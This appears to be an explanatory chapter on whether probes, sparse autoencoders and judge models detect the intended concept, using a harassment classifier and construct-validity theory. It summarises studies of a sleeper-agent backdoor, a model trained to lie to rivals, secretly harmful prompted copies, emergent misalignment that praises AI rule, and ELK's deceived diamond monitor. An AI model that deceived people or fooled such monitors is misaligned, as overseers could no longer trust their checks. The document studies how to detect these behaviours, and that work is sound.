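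## How do learned representations affect what is detected?

A probe uses only a model's activations, so it could pick out werewolves instead of lies only if something in those activations marked werewolves. A judge model has a similar limit, because it applies words like "threat" and "repeated" as its earlier training allows. Examples and definitions both affect a model through its learned representation, meaning the way its activations vary across inputs. Much of a detector's inductive bias therefore comes from a model trained for another purpose.

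### Fitting a direction

A language model turns each input into activations at every layer. Researchers often treat one layer's activations as a point in a space of several thousand dimensions, and a concept as a direction in that space. In *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of research on how neural networks work internally, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) call this a useful approximation that holds in some settings, but some representations do not have this simple form.

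A linear probe estimates the probability that the concept applies as

p = 1 / (1 + exp(−(w · h + b)))

where h is the list of activations, and training adjusts the weights w and the constant b to fit the labels. A simpler method averages the activations over the positive examples and subtracts the average over the negative ones:

u = mean(h | positive) − mean(h | negative)

The result, u, is a concept vector, and a new input's score is h · u. Each method finds a direction along which the positive and negative examples differ, but adds no information about what the concept means. The direction depends on how strongly the model represents each difference.

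Suppose a model has only two activations, one for how insulting a message is and one for how unfamiliar its sender is. The harassment team fits a concept vector using insults from strangers as positive examples and kind notes from friends as negative examples, then sets the threshold halfway between their scores. The table compares two models that differ only in how strongly they represent the sender's unfamiliarity.

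| Message | Model 1 | Score (threshold 8) | Model 2 | Score (threshold 16) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Insult from a stranger, labelled "yes" | (3, 3) | 12 | (3, 5) | 26 |
| Kind note from a friend, labelled "no" | (1, 1) | 4 | (1, 1) | 6 |
| Insult from a friend | (3, 1) | 8 | (3, 1) | 10 |
| Kind note from a stranger | (1, 3) | 8 | (1, 5) | 22 |

With the first model, u is (2, 2), and both unlabelled messages fall on the threshold. With the second, u is (2, 4), so the detector flags a stranger's kind note and passes a friend's insult. The messages and labels were the same, but the second detector mostly detects strangers. Logistic regression similarly tends to rely on features with a wide spread if engineers penalise large weights, as they usually do, because those features need only small weights.

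A fitted direction can also work well for reasons unrelated to its name. Barez and colleagues describe a 2024 experiment on a "sleeper agent", a model that behaves normally if its prompt gives the year as 2023 but follows a hidden harmful policy if the year is 2024. The researchers recorded the model's activations on the question "Are you doing something dangerous?" followed by either "yes" or "no", and subtracted one set from the other. The resulting direction identified the triggered behaviour with an AUROC above 0.99, although the fitting data contained neither the trigger nor any harmful behaviour.

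The researchers suggested that the two kinds of input were so far apart in activation space that many directions would have separated them, so the direction the detector uses may not represent danger. The detector is useful for this sleeper agent either way, but whether it would work on another model, with a subtler difference between its two modes, depends on whether the direction does represent danger.

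### Perfect aliasing

In *The Truth Was Never Gone*, Jayabahu (2026) built a game in which a probe's training labels fit two interpretations exactly. The system prompt tells a model whether an access flag is 0 or 1. A user then claims to be an ally or a rival and asks for the flag's value. The model should tell an ally the truth and a rival the opposite. It answers in a letter code, such as L for 0 and K for 1, that changes on every trial, so no letter always goes with the same answer.

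| Flag | Who asks | True value | Prescribed answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | ally | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | ally | 1 | 1 |
| 0 | rival | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | rival | 1 | 0 |

The model is honest on the ally trials, and the true value is the same as the prescribed answer on every one of them. A probe fitted on these trials to detect truth therefore gets the same labels as one fitted to detect the prescribed answer, and the two end up as the same probe. Jayabahu calls this perfect aliasing. It is a problem for anyone who wants to fit a truth detector on the ally trials and then use it on the rival trials.

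It follows that the probe's two AUROCs on rival trials must add up to one. Take any pair of rival trials, one with the flag at 1 and the other with it at 0. The AUROC for the true value is the share of such pairs in which the flag-1 trial scores higher. The AUROC for the prescribed answer uses the same pairs and scores, but now the flag-0 trial is the positive one, because the model is supposed to answer 1 there. Every pair that counts in favour of one interpretation counts against the other. If ties count as half, then

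AUROC(prescribed answer) = 1 − AUROC(true value)

whatever the model does.

In the main experiment, Jayabahu trained Gemma-2-9B, a 9-billion-parameter model, to play the game for points. It earned 1 point for a truthful answer to an ally and 1.5 for a false answer to a rival, and lost points for the wrong behaviour. After training, the model answered falsely on every rival trial in the evaluation. At the final layer, a probe fitted on ally trials scored 0.006 as a truth detector, averaged over three training runs. By the identity above, the probe scored 0.994 as a detector of the prescribed answer.

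Probes fitted on a mixture of ally and rival trials, labelled with the true value, scored 1.000 on the same activations, so the 0.006 does not mean that the model had learned to hide the truth or no longer represented it. The mixed data made it possible to distinguish the two candidate labels because they differ on rival trials. Natarajan and colleagues' below-chance result on part of MASK could be misread in the same way, though Jayabahu does not claim that aliasing caused it.

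The same labels can produce different kinds of probe. Jayabahu trained Llama-3.1-8B on the game twice, with different step and batch sizes. In one run the model learned to lie to rivals, and the ally-fitted probe scored 0.056 for the truth. In the other it learned to give rivals the same answer whatever the flag was, and the probe scored 0.815. The ally labels had the same ambiguity in both runs, so the difference must come from what the two models had learned to represent.

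The layer a probe reads also affects what it detects. In Jayabahu's main comparisons, wherever the probe fitted on ally trials failed at the final layer, a probe fitted the same way at an earlier layer ranked the rival trials perfectly. One plausible reason is that the later layers prepare the answer, so the prescribed answer may be the more prominent of the two in those layers. An engineer who chooses the layer by accuracy on ally trials won't see this failure, since both probes can be perfectly accurate on those trials.

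In a second experiment, Jayabahu tested one model with 14 versions of its instructions. When the probe was refitted for each version, its AUROC for the truth on rival trials ranged from 0.080 to 1.000. A single probe, fitted on a reference version and then frozen, stayed between 0.875 and 1.000. Most of the apparent change between versions therefore came from refitting, although the low scores made it look as if some instructions had led the model to conceal the flag. For one version, both probes were perfect on held-out ally trials, but on the same rival trials the refitted probe scored 0.080 and the frozen probe scored 0.986.

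However, freezing a probe is not always safer. A probe fitted to this game and then frozen scored as low as 0.282 on a variant in which the model had to work out the flag, whereas refitted probes reached 1.000.

These results come from a single game with one-letter answers, and the prompt states the flag's value. The mixed-fit probe may therefore be detecting that value carried over from the prompt rather than anything the model inferred. The variant just mentioned partly addresses this. In one prompt, queue P holds 74 items, queue Q holds 21, and the flag is 1 if P holds fewer. A probe could recover this inferred flag only deep in the network, whereas it could recover a stated flag by layer 4. However, no model in that variant reliably deceived rivals.

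The mixed-fit probe also had about 700 fitting examples, while the ally-fitted probe had roughly 350. Jayabahu did not compare them with equal numbers, so we cannot tell how much of the improvement came from separating the labels. Another 350 ally trials would not have resolved the ambiguity, because they would have had the same double meaning. Mixed fitting is also harder to use in practice because it requires labelled lies, and a company monitoring a model that nobody has yet caught lying may have none.

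A perfect truth probe does not necessarily show what the model uses, and the same is true of the classifiers that read verbosity from a reward model. When Jayabahu added the mixed-fit direction to the deceptive Gemma model's activations, at most 2 answers in 1,000 became truthful.

### Features that miss their own instances

Researchers can also look for concepts in a model without supplying labels. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that learns a long list of directions, d₁, d₂ and so on, and rebuilds each activation as a sum of a few of them. In its standard form, training minimises

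‖h − Σ zᵢdᵢ‖² + λ Σ |zᵢ|

where zᵢ is the strength of feature i and each direction has length one. The first term penalises poor reconstruction. The second, weighted by λ, penalises the total strength of the active features, which pushes most of them to zero.

The features come without names, so a researcher or a language model looks at the inputs that activate a feature most strongly and guesses what they have in common. This is the reverse of ostensive definition, in which someone who already has a concept picks examples to convey it. Suppose a feature is active on "snake", "silver" and "Sunday". "Starts with S" is a reasonable name for it, but the feature may be inactive on "short".

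Barez and colleagues call this feature absorption. The list may also contain a feature for the word "short", which can replace the general feature because it lowers the training penalty. Suppose the activation for "short" is the sum of two directions of length one at right angles, one for the initial S and one for the rest of the word. Using a feature for each direction at strength 1 gives a penalty of 2λ. A single feature along the sum needs a strength of √2, so its penalty is about 1.41λ, and it rebuilds the activation equally well. Training therefore favours the single feature, and the general feature for an initial S stays inactive.

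Someone who checks the general feature by reading the inputs that activate it will not find this fault, because all of those inputs do start with S. To find the missing cases, they have to start from words that begin with S and check whether the feature activates. In moderation, a "threat" feature might activate on most threats but not on bomb threats, because a more specific feature had absorbed them, and a monitor that uses only the general feature would then miss every bomb threat. Comparing the feature with a probe trained on labelled examples can reveal absorption, but this requires the labels that the method was supposed to make unnecessary.

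The list of features also depends on the random seed and the length of the list. Retraining on the same activations with a different seed often finds fewer than half of the same features, although the common and clear ones tend to reappear. A longer list can split a feature, for instance turning one for "bank" into separate features for investment banks and river banks. A sparse autoencoder offers useful candidates for the model's concepts, but it can't determine how many concepts there are or where the boundaries between them lie.

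### Defining a concept without being able to apply it

A model given a written definition has to connect the words to cases. One precaution is to ask it to explain the concept first. In *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models*, Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues (2025) tested whether models that explain a concept well also apply it well.

Their argument begins with school examinations, where a few questions can show that a student understands a concept correctly because people misunderstand concepts in only a few ways. Someone who thinks a haiku has lines of 5, 8 and 5 syllables will get every haiku wrong in the same way, so one question is enough to expose the mistake.

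Mancoridis and colleagues call a set of questions a keystone if any human who answers all of them correctly must have the correct interpretation of a concept. This guarantee covers only interpretations that humans form, so a language model that can form others may answer every question correctly and still misunderstand the concept. The researchers call this potemkin understanding. In one example, GPT-4o correctly explained the ABAB rhyme scheme, wrote lines that didn't follow it, and then correctly said that they didn't rhyme.

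For the main test, they asked seven models to define 32 concepts from literature, game theory and psychology. The models defined them correctly 94.2% of the time. The researchers then tested each model on the concepts it had defined correctly, asking it to classify examples, write new ones under constraints, and edit examples so that they did or did not fit the concept. Overall failure rates were 0.55 for classification, 0.40 for writing and 0.40 for editing.

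The 55% classification figure is double the models' actual error rate of about 27.5%, scaled so that random guessing scores 1. *Let's look at another LLMs lack true understanding paper*, a critique on the forum LessWrong, argues that the doubling makes the results look worse than they are. It also rejects the assumption that people who can define a concept can use it, since people also show a gap between the two, though perhaps a smaller one.

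The second objection is more serious. Mancoridis and colleagues argue that the tasks were not too hard for people by giving examples of mistakes that no informed human would make, but they report no human error rate to compare with the 27.5%. The psychology questions also used real online forum posts labelled by experts, and some of these posts were probably boundary cases. The study shows that defining a concept correctly is weak evidence of applying it correctly, but not that models are worse than people in this respect.

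The study's other measure needs no outside labels. A model writes an example or a non-example of a concept, then classifies it in a separate conversation. GPT-4o's answers were inconsistent about 32% of the time and o3-mini's about 1.5% (after undoing the same doubling). The critique, too, describes this measure as interesting.

DeepSeek-R1 contradicted itself only about 2% of the time but failed 39% of the writing tasks and about 24% of the classification questions. It could not have been this consistent by simply approving everything it had written, because the test included non-examples. R1 seems to have had fairly stable concepts that differed from the experts'.

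All the models in the study date from 2024 and early 2025, so its error rates should not be applied to current systems.

### One description used in two ways

The result also depends on how a model is used to apply the description. Amram (2026), in *Base Models Can Detect Hidden Intentions That Prompted Classifiers Miss*, compared two methods. One asks a chatbot which of two descriptions fits a text's author. The other uses a base model, which has been trained to predict text but not yet to act as an assistant, and measures how probable the text is after each description.

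The texts came from the chatbot version of Olmo 3, a model with 7 billion parameters. Some copies had an instruction saying that they secretly wished to harm the user but should act helpful, harmless and honest because they had no opportunity to do harm. Others had no such instruction. They all answered everyday questions, such as what to do after a cashier gives too much change. Amram then removed any answer that seemed harmful or otherwise gave the instruction away.

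For each answer x, with A and B as the two descriptions, the base model gives the score

Λ(x) = log P(x | A) − log P(x | B)

A score of 0.7 means the answer is about twice as probable after description A. This is weak evidence, so Amram added up the scores of 30 answers. The totals separated the secretly harmful copies from the ordinary ones with an AUROC of 0.94. GPT-4.1 had an AUROC of 0.48 when asked directly, and the chatbot that had written the answers had an AUROC of 0.36.

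Adding scores helps because a consistent difference grows in proportion to the number of answers, while random variation grows only with its square root. In another test, Amram used number sequences from models told to love either owls or trains. One sequence gave an AUROC of 0.62. If the scores are independent and roughly bell-shaped, 30 sequences should give about 0.95, and Amram measured 0.96. Prompted classifiers reached 0.61 and 0.68 with the same 30 sequences.

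Direct questions worked equally well in some cases. Owl lovers' written answers differed obviously from ordinary ones (56% contained "I", compared with 4%), and the Olmo chatbot separated the two groups perfectly, as did the base model. The base model also failed at some tasks, such as telling secretly harmful copies from secretly friendly ones by their number sequences (AUROC 0.52).

The base model detected a trace of the secretly harmful copies' instructions rather than an intention to harm, since those copies did no more harm than ordinary ones, even when Amram gave them opportunities. Such a detector is easy to mislabel, especially when the description is vaguer. When the description mentioned only that the assistant had a hidden intention, the method still separated harmful copies from ordinary ones at 0.95. It also separated owl lovers from ordinary copies at 1.00, although nobody had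 told the owl lovers to hide anything, so that detector mostly responds to whether the model had any special instructions.

The more specific description of secret harm did better than descriptions of animal lovers, which scored close to chance on the same answers. The method needs a list of specific candidates, and Amram tested it only on small models whose intentions came from a prompt rather than from training. Its scores also overstate the evidence, so they have to be calibrated before anyone can use them as probabilities. Still, the comparison shows that a prompted classifier can fail even when a text contains evidence. A model can draw on different information when it uses the same description to predict text instead of to answer a question.

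### When a description changes what the examples teach

A description can also change what a model learns from the examples that accompany it. In *Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Betley, Tan and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 programming tasks in which the assistant supplied insecure code without saying so. The resulting model gave malicious advice and praised the idea of AI ruling over humans in conversations unrelated to code. It gave such answers about 20% of the time on a set of selected questions, while the original model never did.

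The training data fit both a narrow lesson, "write insecure code", and a broad one, "be the sort of assistant that harms its users". According to Amram, the usual explanation is that a model has already learned about many kinds of character from human writing, so evidence that the assistant behaves badly in one setting makes a generally bad character more likely.

Betley and colleagues also trained a model on data in which the user asked for insecure code for a computer security class. The assistant in the data still wrote insecure code, but the trained model did not show the broad misbehaviour. The request gave the code an innocent explanation, so the code was no longer evidence of malice.

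Inoculation prompting uses this effect deliberately. In *Inoculation Prompting*, Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned a model on answers that were always in Spanish and always in capital letters. Ordinarily the model would learn both habits, but when the training prompts included the instruction "You always speak in Spanish", it learned to use capitals and still answered in English once the instruction was removed. The researchers suggest that the instruction already made Spanish probable, so training put little pressure on the model to change its general behaviour.

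Spanish and capitals are aliased, in the sense used earlier, because every training answer has both. The instruction accounts for one of the two features, so training mostly affects the other, although the two remain aliased in the answers.

A separate paper with the same main title, by Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues (2025), applied the idea to something closer to a classifier. They trained a model to rate restaurant reviews with an ambiance cue like the one described earlier. When the training prompts told the model to favour reviews mentioning ambiance, it relied less on the cue once the instruction was removed. This remedy takes little effort when a team has recognised a cue but can't collect examples without it. It helps much less with cues nobody has noticed, because the instruction has to name the cue. The model also learns to follow the unwanted pattern whenever it receives that instruction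 again.

### Do models and people have the same concepts?

Probes and definitions would both be more reliable if models used the same concepts as people. John Wentworth's natural abstraction hypothesis is a reason to expect that they might. It holds that the structure of the world makes certain summaries useful for prediction, so a wide range of learners, human or artificial, will arrive at them.

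In *Natural Latents* (2025), Wentworth and David Lorell gave conditions under which two learners must share a concept. For example, a coin of unknown bias might be tossed in two batches of a thousand, X₁ and X₂. Once the bias is known, the first batch gives no further information about the second, and either batch alone is enough to estimate the bias closely. Wentworth and Lorell call a variable with both of these properties a natural latent.

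Now suppose another learner makes the same predictions about the tosses but explains them with some other variable, M, which also makes the two batches independent. For simplicity, assume that each batch reveals the bias exactly. The bias is then a function of X₁ and also of X₂. Given M, these two functions are independent, yet they are always equal. Independent quantities can always be equal only if neither varies, so the bias is fixed once M is known. M therefore contains the bias in some form. Wentworth and Lorell show that the result still holds approximately when the conditions hold only approximately.

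The theorem assumes that the two learners make the same predictions about the same observations, and it does not establish how hard it would be to extract the shared concept from M. It also applies to some target concepts better than others. "Dog" is a good candidate for a natural latent because many separate observations of a dog reveal that it is a dog. "Harassment" under a platform's policy is a weaker candidate. Several records might reveal how many messages somebody sent after being asked to stop, but the platform decides whether three such messages are enough, and observations cannot reveal that decision before the platform makes it.

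The opposite worry is ontology mismatch, where the model's basic categories differ from the ones people use. This worry is central to *Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021), which describes an AI that guards a diamond in a vault and predicts what the camera will show. A thief might take the diamond and put a picture of it in front of the camera. The AI's internal model may represent the theft, but the people watching the screen see nothing wrong.

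The owners train a second system, a reporter, to read the AI's internal state and answer the question "Is the diamond still in the vault?" They take the labels from cases that people can judge correctly. At least two reporters fit all the labels: a direct translator, which reports what the AI's model represents about the diamond, and a human simulator, which reports what a person watching the screen would believe. The two give different answers about the thief's picture, the kind of case for which the owners need a reporter.

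This is another case of aliasing, with human belief in place of Jayabahu's prescribed answer. Mixed fitting would require correctly labelled examples in which people are fooled, which human labellers can't supply. Christiano and colleagues consider penalising complicated reporters, in the hope that the translator is simpler than a reporter that simulates a person. The translator probably is simpler if the AI's model has a ready-made variable for the diamond's location. But if the AI models the vault in some alien way, translating could be more complicated than simulating a person, and the penalty would then select the wrong reporter. The dispute over natural abstractions therefore bears directly on which reporter training would produce.

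The evidence on whether different models converge is mixed. Barez and colleagues distinguish the claim that separately trained models develop similar computations from the stronger claim that their internal representations approach a common form. Patterns that recur across models and tasks support the weaker claim, but the stronger one rests mostly on similarity measures that recent studies have found fragile. Amram found that the base model of Qwen, a different family from Olmo, scored 0.82 at distinguishing Olmo's secretly harmful answers from its ordinary ones, while Qwen's chatbot version scored only 0.61 even with the exact instructions.

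Such results show at most that models resemble one another. Models trained on much of the same text could do so without sharing the concepts of the people who wrote it. Barez and colleagues also point out that people choose to call a feature a "borzoi detector", and that several descriptions may fit the same mechanism.

Language models probably learn many human concepts from human writing, as their sensible answers about smiling faces suggest. This helps the direct translator, which has less to translate. But predicting what people write also requires a good model of what people believe, including their mistakes, which is most of what the human simulator needs.

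Some evidence from small cases is encouraging. In *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from Quirky Language Models* (2024), Mallen and colleagues fine-tuned models to answer questions incorrectly whenever the name "Bob" appeared in the prompt. As Jayabahu notes, they recognised that probes fitted on truthful contexts could track either the correct answer or the model's output, and found that probes at the middle layers usually tracked the correct answer. They could tell the two apart because they already knew the correct answers.

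## How can one check that the intended concept is detected?

Mallen and colleagues could tell what their probes were tracking because they had the correct answer to every question. A team with a harassment classifier has only labels from annotators, who may have misunderstood what the team wanted.

Psychologists faced the same problem long before anyone trained a classifier, because nobody can directly observe how anxious a person is. Cronbach and Meehl (1955), in *Construct Validity in Psychological Tests*, imagine a test that correlates at 0.50 with how much students' palms sweat when they are told they have failed an exam. This correlation is enough to use the test to predict sweating, but not to show that it measures proneness to anxiety. The test might measure academic ambition instead, since ambitious students would sweat too.

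More correlations help decide between anxiety and ambition. Suppose the score also correlates at 0.45 with friends' ratings of how tense each student is and at 0.68 with an established anxiety scale, but hardly at all with social class or career aims. This pattern fits anxiety much better than ambition. Cronbach and Meehl called the laws that connect a concept to other concepts and to observable things its nomological network. One checks construct validity by predicting from this network how the scores should behave and testing whether they do.

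A single correlation between a test and another measure can't establish whether the test detects the intended concept, because the other measure may be no more accurate than the test. Cronbach and Meehl describe a psychiatrist who rates a patient as rigid, partly because the patient leaned over to straighten a desk blotter. A test of rigidity that disagrees with this rating is not necessarily wrong. Annotators' labels, which engineers often call "ground truth", can be mistaken in the same way as the psychiatrist's rating.

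### From the idea to the score

*Position* (Wallach, Desai and colleagues, 2025) applies this tradition to AI systems and distinguishes four levels. The background concept is everything people associate with a word such as "harassment". The systematised concept is an explicit definition of which observable things count and how they combine. The instruments, including annotation guidelines, classifiers and scoring rules, produce the measurements, which are the fourth level.

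The first two levels correspond to the harassment team's idea and its written text. The labels and the model's outputs are both measurements, made with different instruments, so an accuracy test compares one set of measurements with another. Wallach and colleagues complain that machine-learning researchers often go straight from the background concept to an instrument. If the result looks wrong, nobody can tell whether the definition or the classifier is at fault. Separating the levels also lets people who can't read code, such as those who receive the abuse, take part in debating the definition.

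A mistake at the second level can affect who receives medical care. *Measurement and Fairness* (Jacobs and Wallach, 2019) discusses models that American hospitals used to choose patients for extra care. The models were meant to find the patients with the greatest needs, but they predicted future costs. Black and white patients with similar needs had incurred different costs because they had different access to care. In one model that other researchers had examined, only 18% of the patients selected were Black, and Black and white patients with the same predicted costs were not equally healthy. More accurate cost predictions would not have corrected this.

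### What a harassment classifier would have to show

Writers on measurement divide the evidence for construct validity into several kinds. The table applies five of them to the harassment classifier.

| Kind of validity | What the team would look for | A bad sign |
|---|---|---|
| Face | The flagged messages look like harassment to moderators and users | Most flags strike moderators as absurd |
| Content | The definition covers all the harassment the team cares about and nothing else, and the classifier follows it | The definition leaves out repeated unwanted messages |
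| Convergent | The verdicts largely match those of another, already validated measure of harassment | The two often disagree and nobody can explain why |
| Discriminant | The scores differ from measures of related things, such as rudeness | The harassment score is almost the same as a count of rude words |
| Predictive | The scores predict relevant events outside the definition, such as recipients blocking senders | Recipients block flagged and unflagged senders equally often |

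Face validity, which means that the results look plausible, is the weakest evidence, because a classifier that responds to rude words instead of the intended concept will still flag mostly plausible examples. Checking content validity, which means that the measure covers the whole concept, requires people who know the subject. In Wallach and colleagues' main example, a team wants to measure text that demeans social groups and lists linguistic patterns to count. Disabled people might object that the list omits descriptions of them as "inspirational", which an engineer could easily take for a compliment.

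Discriminant validity does not require harassment flags to be uncorrelated with rudeness, because harassment is often rude. The team has to decide roughly how strong the correlation should be, and worry if it is much higher or lower. Cronbach and Meehl describe an attitude scale whose makers checked that churchgoers scored differently from other people, and note that a perfect match between scores and attendance would have been suspicious, since some people attend without enthusiasm. Likewise, if the harassment flags coincided exactly with users' reports, the classifier would probably be detecting what people report rather than harassment itself.

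Convergent validity depends on the quality of the other measure. Jacobs and Wallach warn that agreement with a poorly validated measure gives a false sense of security, as when two models of criminal reoffending both count arrests instead of crimes. Agreement between judge models trained on much of the same text may give the same false sense of security.

When measures disagree, it can be hard to know what has gone wrong. Hung (2026), in *How much of a measured AI preference is the model*, tested eight language models with five prompt formats, all meant to measure which of 15 outcomes, such as shutdown or the loss of memory, a model prefers. The main analysis excluded three models that gave too few usable answers. Among the rest, 87.6% of the variance that distinguished one model from another depended on the particular combination of model, format and outcome. Only 12.4% would have stayed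 the same if the format changed. In simulated data without any effect of format, the format-dependent share exceeded 36.5% only one time in twenty.

Hung estimates that a study would need about 38 formats to measure a model's preferences with a reliability of 0.80. The estimate comes from one small research-sprint project. So many formats may be needed because each one measures preferences poorly, or because the models have no stable preferences. Either way, a study that used one format and reported "the model's preferences" would be claiming too much.

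Such checks are less common than one would expect for such an old idea. Schimmack argues in *The Validation Crisis in Psychology* that few psychologists follow Cronbach and Meehl's advice, so the validity of many popular measures is unknown. *Measurement Without Validity* (2026) criticizes the evaluation of AI systems on similar grounds.

### The insulting word and the real target

Ordinary test data can almost completely hide a failure of discriminant validity. Suppose the team collects 1,000 hostile messages. Some contain an insulting word. Some are aimed at a real person rather than, say, a character in a story, and the team counts exactly these as harassment. The ordinary set below reflects how often the two attributes occur together in the team's traffic, while the crossed set has equal numbers of each combination.

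| Insulting word | Real target | Harassment? | Ordinary set | Crossed set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| yes | yes | yes | 475 | 250 |
| no | no | no | 475 | 250 |
| yes | no | no | 25 | 250 |
| no | yes | yes | 25 | 250 |

A classifier that simply follows the insulting word gets the first two rows right and the last two wrong. It therefore scores 950 out of 1,000 on the ordinary set, or 95%, and 500 out of 1,000 on the crossed set, which is no better than tossing a coin. Other rules fail in part:

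| The classifier flags a message if it has | Ordinary set | Crossed set |
|---|---|---|
| an insulting word | 95% | 50% |
| an insulting word and a real target | 97.5% | 75% |
| an insulting word or a real target | 97.5% | 75% |
| a real target | 100% | 100% |

The two middle rules have the same scores, but the "and" rule misses harassment in polite language, while the "or" rule flags rude fiction. To tell them apart, the team has to report the results for each row of the first table separately.

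The ordinary set contains the evidence, since the word-following rule gets all 50 messages in its last two rows wrong. But 25 messages of one kind are too few to measure a partial failure well. If a classifier is right about half the messages of some kind, a sample of 25 estimates that rate with a standard error of 10 percentage points, compared with about 3 for a sample of 250. If the word and the target always appeared together in the traffic, it would contain no messages with only one of them, and somebody would have to write some.

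On traffic like the ordinary set, the word-following rule gets 95% right, so the 50% does not predict the classifier's accuracy in use. The 50% still matters for two reasons. First, the rule misses all harassment that contains no insulting word, so it does not protect people whose harassers write politely. Second, the traffic can change. Once users notice that messages with insulting words disappear, some will leave out the words and keep the hostility. If word and target then agree in only 70% of messages, the same classifier's accuracy drops to 70%.

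A crossed set also reveals only the cues its builders thought of. If every message with a real target happened to contain "you", a classifier that looked only for "you" could score 100% on both sets. Crossing every suspicious attribute soon becomes impractical, because ten yes/no attributes have 1,024 combinations.

### Changing one attribute at a time

A contrast set needs far fewer cases. It consists of a real example and several edited versions, each of which changes one attribute. For example, "Priya from accounts is a pathetic liar" is harassment by the team's definition. Changing it to "Priya from accounts makes everything up and nobody can stand her" removes the insulting word but keeps the real target, so the verdict should stay the same. Changing the original to "The queen in my story is a pathetic liar" makes the target fictional, so the verdict should change.

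The strictest way to score such a set is to give credit only if the classifier gets the original and every edit right. A classifier that looks only for the insulting word gets the original right and both edits wrong. One that flags everything gets the second edit wrong. With ten attributes, changing one at a time takes ten edits per original, instead of the 1,023 needed to cover every combination, but it won't reveal a fault that depends on two attributes changing together.

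It is hard to change only one attribute of a sentence. The first edit about Priya is longer than the original and perhaps a little milder. Bharadwaj and colleagues had this problem in 2025 when they tested reward models with padded and jargon-filled answers, so they rewrote both versions of each answer.

Generating images from a list of settings avoids the problem. Lovering and Pavlick (2022), in *Unit Testing for Concepts in Neural Networks*, drew groups of shapes that varied in layout, shape and outline. The combinations made 18 classes with invented names, such as "dax" for a horizontal arrangement of ovals with clean edges. For the test, they drew every combination with each of 1,000 random choices of size and position. Two images could then differ only in layout, for example, and in whatever followed from it.

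Lovering and Pavlick tested five image models, three of them pretrained on large collections of photographs. When trained on ordinary data from this world, with 1,000 examples of each class, the models named the class correctly about 98% of the time. Lovering and Pavlick then gave each class its own colour and used that colour in 99% of its training images. Colour alone predicted the class almost perfectly in training, but it was useless in the test. The pretrained models still got about 75% right, compared with 5.6% for guessing. Even when colour matched the class on every training image, they classified by shape around half the time.

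Pretraining seems to have given these models a bias towards shape, which is fairly good news. But a test set drawn from the same coloured data would not have shown the drop from 98% to 75%.

A behavioural test suite checks a classifier on a list of situations, much as programmers write small tests for each thing a program should do. One test might contain 100 messages in which people describe abuse they have received, and another might contain 100 politely worded threats. The suite gives a pass rate for each behaviour, which is more useful to an engineer than one overall accuracy. Fein and colleagues used a similar approach in 2026 to check reward models on length, confidence and agreement.

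Failing a test like this shows a definite fault, but passing is weaker evidence. If a classifier gets all 100 polite threats right, its true failure rate on such threats could still be about 3%, since at that rate it would have about a 5% chance of getting 100 in a row right (0.97¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.05). That estimate applies only to threats like those in the test, which often come from a few templates.

Data from a new environment can expose cues that nobody has thought of. A team that trained its classifier on workplace messages might label a sample from a gaming platform, where people insult each other in different words and for different reasons. A test of this kind revealed HaloGuard's false alarms on Indic and Southeast Asian languages. But many things change at once in a new environment, so a fall in accuracy doesn't show which cue was responsible. The new data may also contain the same cue, and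 then the test won't expose it. The network in the tank story would have passed on new photographs if the army had again photographed its tanks on cloudy days.

A team may also need to reconsider the concept itself in a new environment. "I'm going to destroy you" is a threat in an office but friendly teasing before a chess match. Wallach and colleagues therefore hold that a team has to re-examine validity, including whether the definition still fits, whenever it uses an instrument in a new context.

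### Intervening inside the model

All these tests change the input and observe the output. Researchers can also change the model's internal activations to find out whether it uses a concept that a probe can read from them. Lovering and Pavlick designed three tests of internal representations, based on the philosopher Jerry Fodor's account of what a concept must be.

One test is whether the model represents a concept in the same way when it appears alongside different concepts. In one experiment, a probe was trained to recognise the layouts of images in some classes, then tested on classes it had not seen. A probe that had learned each layout from a single class was right about 75% of the time. It did better after training on 15 of the 18 classes, presumably because it could then learn what all the horizontal images, for example, had in common.

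The second test checks whether one concept can be removed without damaging the others. Lovering and Pavlick found the direction in the activations that best separated the layouts and deleted it. A probe for layout should then do no better than chance, while probes for shape and outline should work as before. The models largely passed, although removing one concept sometimes damaged the others when the probes were trained on few classes.

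The third test is the most relevant to a detector. With the layout deleted, the classifier itself should no longer distinguish a "dax" from a class that differs only in layout. All five models failed because their classifiers still distinguished layouts far better than chance, although the probe could no longer find the layout.

Lovering and Pavlick suggest that the classifier may rely on a different part of the representation, perhaps one that stands for "dax" as a whole. But the deletion may have been incomplete, since it removed only the most prominent direction. Deleting more directions also failed, because it made the classifier worse at everything. They conclude that the deletion tool may be the problem and point to newer ones. Jayabahu's 2026 experiment had a similar result. A probe could read the truth perfectly from one direction, but adding that direction made hardly any of the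 model's false answers truthful.

The harassment team could run the corresponding experiment by deleting whatever represents a real target and then running the classifier on the crossed set. If the classifier's verdicts stop depending on the target but it can still recognise insulting words, the team has good evidence that it was using the target. If the verdicts don't change, the result is harder to interpret, because either the classifier never used the target or the deletion missed part of it.

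### When more than one verdict is defensible

So far each test message has had one correct verdict, but boundary cases may not. This is a problem for teams that want to replace human raters with a judge model, because they usually first measure how often the model's verdicts match people's.

A more basic check is to run the judge twice on the same messages and see whether its verdicts match. *Rating Roulette* (Haldar and Hockenmaier, 2025) found that judge models gave inconsistent ratings across repeated runs. If each message has one correct yes-or-no verdict and the two runs differ on 10% of messages, one run must be wrong on each of those messages, so the judge's average error rate across the two runs is at least 5%, whatever the correct verdicts are. *Neither Valid nor Reliable?* (2025) examines judge models for both reliability and Jacobs and Wallach's kinds of validity.

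Agreement with people is harder to interpret. *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy* (Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues, 2025) describes "rating indeterminacy", in which a single rater can consider both "yes" and "no" reasonable because the instructions are vague or the message lacks context. Unlike disagreement between raters, it can arise with only one rater. Most rating tasks force the rater to choose one answer, so the record doesn't show that she found both reasonable.

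Suppose raters must answer "yes" or "no" when asked whether a message is harassment, and 20% think only "yes" is reasonable, 50% think only "no" is, and 30% would accept either. If those 30% choose at random, 35% of the answers will be "yes" and 65% "no". The same figures would result if 35% of raters were sure of "yes" and 65% were sure of "no". But half the raters accept "yes" in the first case, and only 35% do in the second. A platform that wanted to hide any message that at least half its raters could reasonably call harassment would need to hide this one only in the first case, and it couldn't distinguish the two cases from the raters' answers.

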